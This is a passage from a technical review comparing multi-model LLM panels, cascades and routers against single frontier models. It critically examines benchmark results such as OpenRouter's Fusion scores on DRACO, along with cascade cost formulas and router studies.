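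To separate the effects of quality and variety, they fitted a linear equation to about 70 panels on each benchmark:

panel score = α × quality + β × diversity + γ

Quality is the average accuracy of the models that write the drafts. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains. Both are measured in standard deviations, so their coefficients can be compared. A rise of one standard deviation in quality went with a gain of 2.6 points on MMLU, 4.5 on CRUX and 4.7 on MATH. For diversity, the gains were 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8. Diversity helps, but adding a weak model usually lowers quality more than it raises diversity.

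In a later experiment, Qwen2-7B merged 30 of its own drafts on MMLU. Adding drafts from Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as accurate as Qwen, raised the score by around 2 points, while adding drafts from DeepSeek-Coder, which is about 5 points less accurate, lowered it by more than 1.5 points. Mixing drafts from two similarly accurate models did not always give the best score, however. Qwen scored 71.3 percent when it merged six Llama drafts and 70.7 percent when it merged three drafts from each model.

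Some results favour mixing more strongly. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that, with eight agents, a mixture of three models beat the best single model by up to 14 points on a formal logic test. But its agents voted or debated, so the result is weak evidence about merging drafts.

### Picking a draft instead of merging

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that the dispute over mixing is really about how a system uses its drafts. Suppose the drafts have average quality M and the best draft for each question has average quality O. A selector with skill s, from 0 for random choice to 1 for perfect choice, then delivers

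s × O + (1 − s) × M

and a mixed panel beats its best single model, with quality B, only if

s > (B − M) / (O − M)

If a mixed panel's drafts average 60, the best draft for each question averages 80, and the best model alone averages 70, then picking drafts at random scores 10 points below using that model alone. To beat that model, the selector has to close more than half of the 20-point gap between a random draft and the best one.

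In their experiment, a mixed team answered 42 open-ended tasks, and a panel of judge models compared its answers with those of Claude Opus alone. The team's win rate was 0.81 when a judge picked one draft, but 0.18 when a model merged the drafts. The panel did not prefer the merged answer on any of the 42 tasks. This is the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found.

The size of the effect is doubtful because the judging partly overlapped with the selection. With fully independent judges, the effects kept the same direction but shrank by 53 to 67 percent. The theory also assumes that a synthesizer can do no better than the average draft, but the lease example shows how two half-right drafts can be merged into a right answer. The two studies used different models, tasks and graders, and a 2024 synthesizer working on patchy drafts may have had more to fix. Neither study establishes whether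 merging drafts or picking one is better in general.

### OpenRouter's Fusion and the DRACO benchmark

OpenRouter's Fusion is the best-known recent panel. OpenRouter has a commercial interest in the result because it sells access to models from many companies, and every Fusion request uses several of them. Its *Fusion Router* documentation recommends the product for research questions and other cases where avoiding a mistake is worth paying for a few extra calls. The panel members work in parallel, and each can search the web. A judge model compares their responses, and then the model that the user originally called writes the final answer. This often takes two to three times as long as a normal call.

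Brian Thomas of OpenRouter published a first set of scores on 29 May in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (2026) and a larger set in June in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*. Both use DRACO, a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DRACO* that they built its 100 research tasks from real user requests, most of which had left the user dissatisfied. A typical task is to write a market analysis with figures, sources and practical advice. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of 39 criteria, about half of which cover factual accuracy.

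A grading model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is

(sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

as a percentage, with anything below zero counted as zero. Some criteria describe errors and have negative weights. Suppose a rubric has positive criteria worth 10, 10 and 5 and a false claim worth −10. An answer that meets the first and third but makes the false claim scores (10 + 5 − 10) / 25, or 20 percent.

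| System | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 alone | – | 65.3 (93 tasks) |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 40.6 | 60.3 |
| Claude Opus alone (4.7 in May, 4.8 in June) | 50.3 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 27.3 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 43.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 42.0 | 43.1 |
| Budget panel: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.8 | 64.7 |
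| Opus fused with itself | – | 65.5 |
| Opus and GPT-5.5 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| Opus, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | – | 69.0 (93 tasks) |

Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for every June panel. In May, Gemini 3 Flash wrote it for the budget panel, and Opus 4.7 wrote it for the panel with GPT-5.5.

These scores depend heavily on the grader. When Zhong and colleagues scored the same answers with three graders, Perplexity's own system got 70.5, 50.4 and 75.5. The order of systems was stable only near the top, although Zhong and colleagues call it stable and Thomas repeats this. OpenAI's o3 research system was 5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 when Gemini 3 Pro was the grader, but 9 points behind when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. OpenRouter's main grader was Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its scores can't be compared with those in the DRACO paper.

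### Does three quarters of the gain come from synthesis?

Opus 4.8 scored 58.8 alone. Merging two Opus drafts raised the score to 65.5, a gain of 6.7 points, and replacing one of those drafts with one from GPT-5.5 raised it to 67.6. The claim that about three quarters of Fusion's gain comes from synthesis is based on these scores, since 6.7 of the 8.8 points gained, or 76 percent, needed no second model. For the three-model panel, which scored 68.3, the share is 71 percent. Thomas is more careful and attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the gain to synthesis.

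Synthesis alone shouldn't get credit for those 6.7 points, because two runs of Opus also search the web twice, find different pages and follow different lines of thought. The benchmark fixed the number of tool calls, and Thomas suspects that Opus 4.8 would have scored higher with more. The obvious control, one Opus run with twice the search budget, is missing. If that run scored 63, for example, well over half of the gain would come from extra research rather than merging.

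The June scores do support the narrower claim that most of the improvement over Opus alone doesn't require a model from another company. This agrees with Li and colleagues. Mixing the two models still scored 2.1 points higher, as their equation would predict for models of nearly equal quality. But GPT-5.5 alone was slightly better than Opus alone, and OpenRouter did not report a score for GPT-5.5 fused with itself.

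### How cheap the budget panel was

In June the budget panel of three cheap models came within 0.6 points of Fable 5 at half the cost, by OpenRouter's estimate. It scored 4.4 points higher than its best member, DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Opus 4.8 merged the drafts, so the system still needed a frontier model for the step that seems to matter most.

The May version is the better test of a second-tier pool because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the final answers. It scored 63.8, while GPT-5.5, then the highest-scoring single model in the table, scored 60.4. Taken at face value, this result shows cheaper models beating a frontier model on a demanding benchmark.

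Some of the May scores look wrong. The panel's three members scored 42.0, 40.6 and 27.3 alone, so their merged answers supposedly beat the best of them by almost 22 points. By June, DeepSeek V4 Pro had risen from 40.6 to 60.3 and Kimi K2.6 from 27.3 to 53.7, under the same model names. GPT-5.5 and the two Gemini models moved by less than two points, so a general change in grading is an unlikely cause. Thomas acknowledges in June that DeepSeek's score is surprising but doesn't explain the jump.

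A technical fault, such as failed searches, may have spoiled the solo runs of the two open models in May. The huge gain that month would then be mostly an artefact of bad baselines. But the panel's own score rose by only 0.9 points from May to June, despite a much stronger synthesizer in June. It should have risen more if the fault had also spoiled the May drafts. Without the individual answers, it is hard to say which of these scores to trust.

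Another problem is that models with web search were finding the DRACO grading rubric online, as OpenRouter discovered during testing. It blocked the sites that hosted the rubric, and Thomas states that all the June results came after the block. The May post doesn't mention a block. A panel with three members searching has more chances to find the rubric than a single model does, so a leak could have especially inflated the May panel score. A leak would not explain why DeepSeek and Kimi did so badly alone that month.

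Fable 5's score has a different flaw, which is that it covers only 93 of the 100 tasks. Its content filters blocked the other seven, and OpenRouter left those out of the average. The budget panel's 64.7 covers all 100. The panel was ahead of Fable 5 on the 93 shared tasks only if it averaged less than about 57 on the other seven. If the blocked tasks counted as zeros, as they would for a user who needed all 100 answers, Fable 5's score would fall to 60.7.

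The 0.6-point gap between the budget panel and Fable 5 on DRACO is too small to interpret. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study on the same 100 tasks, found that differences between a panel and its members had 95 percent intervals of one to two points either way. If OpenRouter's data are similarly noisy, the budget panel and Fable 5 were level, while the 6.7-point gain from fusing Opus with itself is well beyond chance.

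The same caution applies to Gemini 3.1 Pro. When OpenRouter added it to the May panel of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scores fell in six of ten subject areas, by 2.7 points in general knowledge and 1.6 in tasks that ask for hard-to-find facts. They rose in the other four, by 2.4 points in academic research. Thomas took this as a sign that one member can hold back the others. But most areas have only six to twelve tasks, and the overall score fell by only 0.1 points. In June, the same addition raised it by 0.7. The third draft, from a model scoring about 15 points below the other two, probably contributed almost nothing, and it required another full research run.

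OpenRouter does not present Fusion as a substitute for Fable 5. When Thomas answered that question on 14 June, just after Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5, one reason he gave was that DRACO has no long-horizon tasks.

### TrustedRouter's reproduction and an independent test

vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) repeats OpenRouter's scores as a reason to build panels into its own software, and says plainly that it did not run the benchmark. TrustedRouter, a competing routing service, did. In the first version of its post, *Surpassing Fable Frontier Performance with Fusion*, dated 17 June, it reports 70.6 on the same 100 tasks, again with Opus 4.8 as synthesizer and a Gemini 3.1 Pro grader. The panel combined GPT-5.5, Opus, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

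TrustedRouter published every prompt, tool call and graded answer, which makes its result much easier to check than OpenRouter's. The result supports the finding that a frontier pool with a strong synthesizer can score around 70 on DRACO. It doesn't support the stronger claim about cheap models, because GPT-5.5 and Opus were both on the panel. The lead of 1.6 points over OpenRouter's best panel is also weak evidence that the open models were responsible, because TrustedRouter used a different set-up and more drafts. TrustedRouter nevertheless presents the result as an argument for open models.

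In September 2026, Wu and colleagues gave all 100 DRACO tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, without web search. Grok 4.6 then merged the three drafts for each task in two stages much like Fusion's. It first turned the drafts into structured notes on claims, conflicts and sources, then wrote the answer from those notes in a separate call. The team also tried direct fusion, in which Grok reads the drafts and writes the answer in one call. DeepSeek Flash graded everything on a finer scale than the original benchmark uses. Wu and colleagues had no funding for the study and declare no competing interests.

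| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Best draft for each task, chosen after grading | 72.4 |
| Two-stage panel | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 70.5 |
| Direct fusion | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 62.7 |
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.2 |

The panel of frontier models beat Claude Opus 5, its best single model, on 49 tasks, lost on 49 and tied on two. The full process generated almost three times as many output tokens as Opus 5 alone.

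Two differences could explain why OpenRouter's gain was so much larger. The models here had no web search, so extra drafts brought no extra research. Their scores were also further apart: Opus 5 was almost 6 points ahead of the next model, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were about one point apart in June. Both explanations fit the earlier evidence, but Wu and colleagues tested neither, and they did not fuse Opus 5 with itself.

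Merging the drafts worked much better than choosing one at random, contrary to what the theory of Maryanskyy and colleagues assumes. The three drafts averaged 66.0 and the best draft per task averaged 72.4, so by the theory's formula a selector would need a skill of about 0.71 to match Opus 5. The two-stage panel performed like a selector with a skill of 0.78, and direct fusion like one with a skill of 0.49. On 42 tasks the panel beat the best of its three drafts, which no selector can do.

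It is unclear whether the separate analysis stage helps. The two-stage panel led direct fusion by 1.9 points over all 100 tasks, but its whole advantage comes from 32 tasks on which the service reported different Grok version labels for the two methods. The two-stage panel led by more than 9 points on average on those tasks, while direct fusion led by 1.7 points on the 68 tasks where the labels matched.

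Wu and colleagues also measured how often the merged answer kept individual details from the drafts. When all three drafts satisfied a rubric criterion, the two-stage panel's answer did so 99 percent of the time. The rate fell to 86 percent when two drafts satisfied it and to 51 percent when only one did. With direct fusion, the rate for a single draft was 44 percent. A synthesizer is better than a vote at keeping a minority answer, but it still drops about half of the useful details that only one model supplied, and those details are the main reason to consult different models.

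Some of the loss comes from caution. On a task about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans, the Grok analyst excluded any ranking of insurers that lacked a comparison of policy wording. The rubric gave points for a ranking, and the panel scored 57.4, below all three of its drafts. A careful reader might well prefer the panel's answer, so some of the measured loss may come from the rubric rather than the method.

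## Cascades that pass hard questions to a stronger model

A cascade runs a cheap model on every question and calls a strong one only when the confidence score of the cheap model's answer falls below a set threshold. The strong model then answers the question from scratch. A panel, by contrast, produces several draft answers to every question, however easy.

### What a cascade saves and what it loses

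Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, give the expected cost per question of a two-model cascade as

cheap cost + d × strong cost

where d is the share of questions that move up. If a cheap call costs 1, a strong call costs 20 and 30 percent of questions move up, the average is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7, compared with 20 for always calling the strong model. At these prices the cascade saves money as long as the cheap model keeps more than 5 percent of the questions. The confidence check can add to the bill, and *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) includes a separate term for it. If the check needs five cheap samples instead of one, the average in this example rises from 7 to 11.

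Suppose the cheap model keeps 70 percent of the questions and gets 95 percent of them right, and the strong model gets 75 percent of the rest right. The cascade's accuracy is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 75 = 89.0 percent. The strong model alone would get 97 percent of the questions the cheap model keeps right, for an overall accuracy of 90.4 percent. The cascade is 1.4 points less accurate and costs 65 percent less.

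Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of a mistake. If a strong call costs two cents, the cascade saves 1.3 cents per question and makes 1.4 extra mistakes per hundred questions, so it loses money once a mistake costs more than about 93 cents. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, made this comparison on 250 of the hardest MATH problems, using cascades that ended in Qwen3 235B, a large open model. Calling Qwen3 alone was generally better once a mistake cost more than 10 cents. When they also priced waiting time at $30 an hour, that threshold rose to $10, still far below the $100 to $1,000 they estimate for an error in medical diagnosis.

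They also give a formula that separates the value of the confidence check from the value of simply using the strong model more:

error = (1 − d) × cheap error + d × strong error + Cov(deferral, strong mistakes) − Cov(deferral, cheap mistakes)

The first two terms give the error rate if the system deferred questions at random. Each covariance measures how much more often deferral coincides with a model's mistakes than it would by chance. In the example, suppose the cheap model would get 40 percent of the deferred questions right, which makes its overall accuracy 78.5 percent. Random deferral would then give the cascade an accuracy of 82.1 percent. The confidence check raises that to 89.0 percent because deferral coincides more strongly with the cheap model's mistakes than with the strong model's.

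### Confidence signals and how they fail

Dou and colleagues point out that no confidence threshold can separate confidently wrong answers from correct answers to easy questions. In the lease example, a cheap model that overlooks the month-end clause may give 13 May a high probability, repeat it in every sample and approve it on a second reading. The main confidence signals differ in how often they miss such errors and how much they cost.

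Token probabilities take almost no extra compute, because the model calculates them anyway. A common score is the entropy of the model's choice at each token, −Σ p × log₂ p, which is zero when one token has all the probability. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested models of up to about a billion parameters on five benchmarks. In 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and benchmark, average entropy was close to zero whether the answer was right or wrong. The models usually replied with a letter or a single word and put nearly all the probability on it.

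Other small models give a usable but weak signal of which questions to pass on. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 49.5 percent and a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 67.5 percent. Sending the 20 percent of questions with the highest entropy to the larger model raised accuracy to 53.9 percent. Sending a random 20 percent would have raised it to 53.1 percent, so choosing by entropy added only 0.8 points.

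Agreement among samples often works better. Mudgal drew five answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups. In one case, a model answered D with a token entropy of zero, but its five samples were D, A, B, D and C, so the question went to the larger model, which answered it correctly. This check used around 640 tokens per question, against 2 to 120 for a single answer. It also failed for Gemma 3 1B, which gave consistent wrong answers. Larger models can have the same problem. Ding found that GPT-4.1's most consistent answers on GPQA were wrong almost half the time.

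Mudgal's largest gains, of 50 percentage points, warrant caution. Each test had only 20 to 50 questions, and some small models scored far below chance, in one case 8 percent on a test with two options. The grader probably could not read the format of many of their replies, so a larger model may have fixed the format as much as the reasoning.

Dou and colleagues set the agreement threshold from a target error rate. They sample 16 answers to each of a set of questions with known solutions, then choose the share of samples an answer needs to stay in contention so that the right answer stays in for, say, 95 percent of questions. On a new question, the system accepts an answer only if it alone reaches that share. If the samples split 10, 4, 1 and 1 and the required share is one half, the user gets the first answer. If the required share is one fifth, two answers remain and the question goes to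 a stronger model.

With two models and a 5 percent allowance at each, this rule accepts a wrong answer on at most 10 percent of questions, if new questions resemble the calibration set. It meets that limit by deferring more questions, and is no better at spotting confident mistakes. If the samples for more than 5 percent of the calibration questions don't include the right answer, the rule can't eliminate any option and defers every question.

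In self-checking, a model reads its own answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. More accurate models aren't always better at this. In Zellinger and Thomson's tests, Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate alone than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B but better at recognizing its own mistakes. The cascade from Llama 405B to Qwen3 outperformed Qwen3 alone even when a mistake cost up to $10,000. Llama 405B also graded the answers, which could have biased the result, though Zellinger and Thomson expect little bias because it was given the reference solutions. The result comes from only one model and 250 problems.

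A separate scorer can learn to recognize bad answers from labelled examples, and it may catch the lease mistake if its training data includes similar leases. It has little basis for judging answers to unfamiliar questions. For code, the system can run tests instead. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) describes a cascade of open models on a local machine that switches to a stronger model only after a program fails a test, though the tests can miss bugs.

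Agents that operate a computer need repeated checks. *LEASH* (2026) measures uncertainty before the task and after each action by the weak agent. Once uncertainty crosses a threshold, the strong agent receives the current screenshot and recent steps and keeps control until the end of the task. It may therefore have to deal with earlier mistakes that the weak agent made when measured uncertainty was low.

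### From FrugalGPT to a theory that includes routing

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) popularized cascades of commercial language models. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict whether an answer to a given question was right. An optimizer then chose three models and the thresholds for accepting their answers to maximize accuracy within a budget.

One task was to classify what news headlines implied about the price of gold. The optimizer put GPT-J first, J1-Large second and GPT-4, a frontier model at the time, last. The system accepted GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96 and J1-Large's if it scored above 0.37, and otherwise used GPT-4. This cascade cost 80 percent less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5 percent more accurate. With a smaller budget, FrugalGPT matched GPT-4's accuracy for 98 percent less. The savings were 73 percent on a legal classification task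 and 59 percent on reading comprehension, where the best single model was GPT-3.

A cascade can beat its strongest model only by keeping cheaper models' answers that are right where the strongest model would be wrong. This was possible on the headlines, because individual cheap models were right and GPT-4 was wrong on up to about 6 percent of the questions. But the scorer was trained on a large set of labelled headlines, while GPT-4's prompt included only eight examples. A small classifier trained directly on the same labels might also have done well, but the paper doesn't test one.

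A later test on harder and more varied questions was much less favourable. Li and colleagues trained a FrugalGPT-style cascade from Qwen3-235B to GPT-5 for their router benchmark. Over ten datasets, the cascade averaged 59.7 percent at 47 percent of GPT-5's cost, compared with 55.7 for Qwen3 alone and 66.0 for GPT-5 alone. Sending a random 44 percent of questions to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen3 would have cost the same, with a slightly higher expected score of about 60.2. On GPQA the cascade scored 59.7 percent, barely above Qwen3's 58.7 and far below GPT-5's 84.3, so the scorer evidently accepted many wrong answers. This was a single configuration, and better tuning might have helped.

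Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, treat a cascade as a series of routing decisions. Before each call, the system estimates the quality q and cost c of every available option and picks the one with the highest

q − λ × c

where λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose the cheap model has an expected quality of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5, and the strong one has 0.8 and 1. With λ at 0.1, their values are 0.45 and 0.70, so the system goes straight to the strong model and saves the cheap call. With λ at 1, the values are 0 and −0.2, so it starts with the cheap model. After each answer it updates the estimates and decides whether to stop or call another model. It can even fall back on a cheaper model if the strong answer looks bad. Dekoninck and colleagues call this cascade routing.

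It can be proved that the usual threshold rule is optimal only under restrictive conditions, including that the estimated quality of the later models does not vary with the question. A plain threshold ignores whether the strong model is likely to do any better. Cascading makes sense only if seeing an answer reveals much more about its quality than the question alone did, and otherwise the system should simply route.

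Their experiments compare these methods by average quality over a range of budgets. RouterBench contains recorded answers from eleven models, ranging from Mistral-7B to GPT-4. In these experiments, its quality estimates are the true scores with artificial noise added. The last column uses token probabilities from three Gemma models on multiple-choice questions.

| Method | RouterBench, low noise | RouterBench, high noise | SWE-Bench, ten models | Gemma models |
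|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix of the best-value models | 70.5 | 70.5 | 40.5 | 61.7 |
| Routing | 83.3 | 72.5 | 40.5 | 64.4 |
| Threshold cascade | 84.3 | 69.7 | 38.5 | 54.3 |
| Improved cascade | 84.4 | 70.3 | 53.2 | 62.8 |
| Cascade routing | 87.3 | 74.2 | 54.2 | 64.8 |

On SWE-Bench, cascade routing beat a random mix of models by almost 14 points, but it did so by checking each program against the benchmark's own tests, which a real user would rarely have. With token probabilities, which a real system could use, the threshold cascade did worse than a random mix of Gemma models, and cascade routing beat plain routing by only 0.4 points. The theory gives a better decision rule, but most of the benefit depends on accurate quality estimates.

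### When both models find the same questions hard

*Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) derives that, if cost doesn't matter, a cascade should keep the cheap model's answer when that answer's chance of being right is at least the strong model's overall accuracy. This rule assumes that the confidence scores are accurate and that the strong model is equally accurate however confident the cheap model is. In the worked example, the strong model scores 90.4 percent overall but only 75 percent on the questions passed to it. A threshold of 90.4 percent would therefore pass on some questions that the cheap model was more likely to get right.

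*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) shows in simulation that a confidence score can predict a model's errors well and still be worse than chance at choosing which questions to pass on. The study uses eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, and measures confidence scores by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. The real scores in the chosen two-model cascades had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.80. Bouchard then simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.9. Scores that reflected only the current model's own correctness improved accuracy on MATH by an average of 3.9 points over passing questions on at random. Scores that mostly reflected difficulty shared by all the models left accuracy 1.1 points below random, because the cascade passed on questions that the later models also got wrong.

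With real scores, two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points. Nearly all of these budgets were too small to run the most accurate model on every question, so this doesn't show that the cascades beat that model. Allowing more than two models improved average accuracy in only 17 of 135 comparisons, and never by more than 0.43 points. One scorer was instead trained to predict, from the question and answer, how much better the next model would do. It gave the best two-model results on three of the five benchmarks but the worst on MMLU.

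The same problem appears when models grade other models' work. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cascades matched the best large language model judge at less than half its cost on seven panels of test data. But the cheap and expensive judges tended to fail on the same items. When the comparison also included the cheaper judges on their own, the cascades did worse than the best single judge on seven of nine panels.

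A cascade can also decline a hard question early, without passing it to the stronger model, if both models are likely to get it wrong. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) tested this on six benchmarks and found that, on average, it cut cost by 13.0 percent and the error rate by 5.0 percent, while the rate of unanswered questions rose by 4.1 percent. This is useful in medicine or finance, where a person can take over, but it doesn't help a pool of weaker models answer more of the questions a frontier model can.

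### Cascades without a frontier model at the top

A cascade returns the strong model's answer to every question it defers. In the worked example, accuracy falls from 89.0 percent to the cheap model's 78.5 percent without the strong model. Replacing the strong model with a second-tier model that got 60 percent of the deferred questions right would raise accuracy only to 84.5 percent. Most cascades that match a frontier model do so by calling it on the hard questions, so they show that users need the frontier model less often but don't show that they can replace it.

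Some cascades use only small models. *JevCascade* (2026) tested models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the purpose of a customer's request. Across seven sources of questions, its cascades matched the accuracy of a single answer from a 9-billion-parameter model with 1.0 to 6.3 units of computation instead of 11, and they could exceed that accuracy on six of the seven. However, the confidence check did not beat random deferral on every source. Dou and colleagues tested two-model cascades from four open model families on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks. Their deferral rule beat the best tuned threshold in most combinations of family and benchmark, but the top model was only a larger member of the same family.

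In Mudgal's experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the stronger model, even at this scale. When the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 passed its uncertain questions to the 1.7-billion-parameter version, average accuracy rose by 3 points. When it passed them to Phi-3.5-mini, a better model with 3.8 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 26 points. Both cascades used the same small model and confidence check. None of the seven methods compared sent every question to Phi-3.5-mini, so it is unclear whether the small model contributed anything to accuracy.

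## Routers that pick a model for each question

A router chooses one model to answer each question, based only on the question itself, so it has to predict which models will get it right. Choosing in advance avoids an expense of cascades, which run the cheap model even when they discard its answer.

### How a router learns to choose

To train a router, a developer runs every model in the pool on questions with known answers and records which models were right and what each call cost. An embedding model then turns each question into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar vectors. From the vectors and the records, the router learns to estimate p, the chance that a given model will answer a new question correctly. The simplest method looks up the stored questions nearest to the new one. If a model got eight of the ten nearest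 right, its p is 0.8. Other methods train a neural network to estimate p.

The router then weighs p against cost, much as Dekoninck and colleagues' cascade routing does. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, write the rule as picking the model with the highest

(1 − λ) × p − λ × c

where c is the model's cost, rescaled to be comparable with p. With λ at zero only accuracy counts, and with λ at one only cost does.

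How much a router can gain depends on how often the models disagree. Suppose two models are each right on 60 percent of questions, and both are right on 45 percent. Each is then the only one right on another 15 percent, so an oracle that picks a correct model whenever there is one scores 75 percent. The router's choice matters only on the 30 percent of questions that exactly one model gets right. If it picks the correct model on 70 percent of those, it scores 45 + 0.7 × 30 = 66 percent. Choosing at random would score 60 percent, the same as either model alone, so this router closes 40 percent of the gap to the oracle.

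Routing is harder when one model is stronger than the other. If one model answers 70 percent of questions correctly, the other 50 percent, and both are right on the same 40 percent, a perfect router would score 80 percent. But the stronger model is already right on three quarters of the questions that only one model answers correctly. A router that picks the right model for 70 percent of those questions scores 68 percent overall, which is worse than always using the stronger model.

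### Ten small models against GPT-4.1

*The Avengers* compares a routed pool of small models with frontier models on 15 datasets covering mathematics, code, logic, knowledge and emotion in dialogue. It sets aside 70 percent of the questions for calibration, turns them into vectors and sorts these into 64 clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre. It then scores every model on the questions in each cluster.

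They used the same scores to choose the pool of models. Starting from 22 open models of about 7 billion parameters, they ranked the models within each cluster, gave each model the sum of 1/rank over all clusters, and kept the top ten. This favours specialists. Over two clusters, for example, a model that comes first and tenth gets 1.1, while one that comes second in both gets 1.0. Building and running the system requires no neural network training. For a new question, it finds the nearest cluster, calls that cluster's best model ten times and returns the most common answer.

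| System | Average over 15 datasets |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.2 |
| Best single small model, with voting | 60.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2 |
| Best small model for each dataset, with voting | 69.6 |
| *The Avengers* | 70.5 |
| Oracle for the ten small models | 83.7 |

The router scored almost 10 points higher than the best single small model. Most of that gain came from identifying the type of question, since using the best small model for each dataset would have given nearly 9 of those points. Some of its choices were surprising, such as sending about half of the school science questions in one dataset to Fin-R1, a model built for finance.

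The win over GPT-4.1 is much less secure. The average lead is only 1.3 points, and GPT-4.1 got a very oddly low 57.7 percent on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, while the older GPT-4o got 82.6. If GPT-4.1 had matched GPT-4o there, it would have averaged 70.9 and finished ahead.

Voting also helped the small models. In a separate test without the code datasets, it raised the system's score from 59.2 with single answers to 67.0 with ten samples per question. The paper describes using voting for the small models and the competing routers, but not for the GPT models.

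Combining models contributed little to the system's advertised 18 percent advantage over GPT-4.1 in mathematics (11 percentage points). On all three mathematics datasets, the system scored within 0.2 points of one of its own models, a small one distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

The GPT models in the comparison are also outdated. *The Avengers* appeared at AAAI in March 2026 but still used the same three GPT models, the newest from April 2025. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, GPT-4.1 had scored 45.0 percent and the ten-model system 61.7 percent. In LLMRouterBench, a router benchmark from January 2026, Li and colleagues report 76.7 percent for Qwen3-8B, a single small model answering once.

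Their data also allow a comparison with GPT-5, because they tested small and larger models on three of the same benchmarks. The routers in this test return one answer without a vote, so voting might add a few points to the first column.

| Benchmark | *The Avengers* router, 20 small models | Oracle for the 20 small models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 71.1% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.2% | 79.7% | 85.7% |
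| GPQA | 59.3% | 97.0% | 84.3% |

The small-model pool was 17 to 25 points behind GPT-5. On the coding contest problems in LiveCodeBench, even perfect selection of a model for each question would have left it 6 points short. By August 2026, when Lee tested a pool with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, GPT-5 was no longer a frontier model.

### LLMRouterBench

Papers that introduce new routers usually claim to beat older ones, but each paper tends to use its own models and questions. Li and colleagues compared ten routing methods on the same models and questions. They recorded nearly 392,000 answers from 33 models on 21 datasets, which took about $2,800 in fees and 1,000 hours of GPU time. Twenty small models answered 15 of the datasets, and 13 larger models, from cheap open ones up to GPT-5, answered ten. They trained each router on 70 percent of the questions and tested it on the other 30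 percent, using five random splits.

| | 20 small models | 13 larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8 | 53.5 |
| Lowest-scoring trained router | 61.3 (RouterDC) | 57.6 (HybridLLM) |
| Best single model | 68.0 (Qwen3-8B) | 66.0 (GPT-5) |
| Best router | 71.9 (*The Avengers*) | 68.6 (Avengers-Pro) |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Oracle | 91.6 | 85.7 |

In the small-model pool, four of the five routers scored between 70.3 and 71.9. MODEL-SAT, which trains about 14 billion parameters, tied with the clustering method, which trains none. Replacing the embedding model with a much weaker one lowered the clustering method's score by only about a point. Routing beat the best single model in this pool by up to four points.

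With the larger models, three of the six methods beat GPT-5. Avengers-Pro, a cost-aware version of the clustering router, could also match GPT-5's average at 31.7 percent lower cost. HybridLLM and the FrugalGPT cascade fell well short of GPT-5.

OpenRouter's automatic router, the commercial entrant, scored 49.7 on the nine datasets it could run, where GPT-5 alone scores 65.6, and it cost only 23 percent less than GPT-5. OpenRouter sets its own pool, which included GPT-5 but also many weaker models, so this is a test of the product as sold in December 2025 rather than a controlled test of its method.

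Even Avengers-Pro, which beat GPT-5 on average, scored lower than it on seven of the ten datasets. About 70 percent of its net gain came from SWE-Bench, the set of real software bugs, where GPT-5 fixed an unusually low 16.7 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 35.3 percent. Sending only the software bugs to Claude Sonnet 4 and everything else to GPT-5 would have captured most of the benefit.

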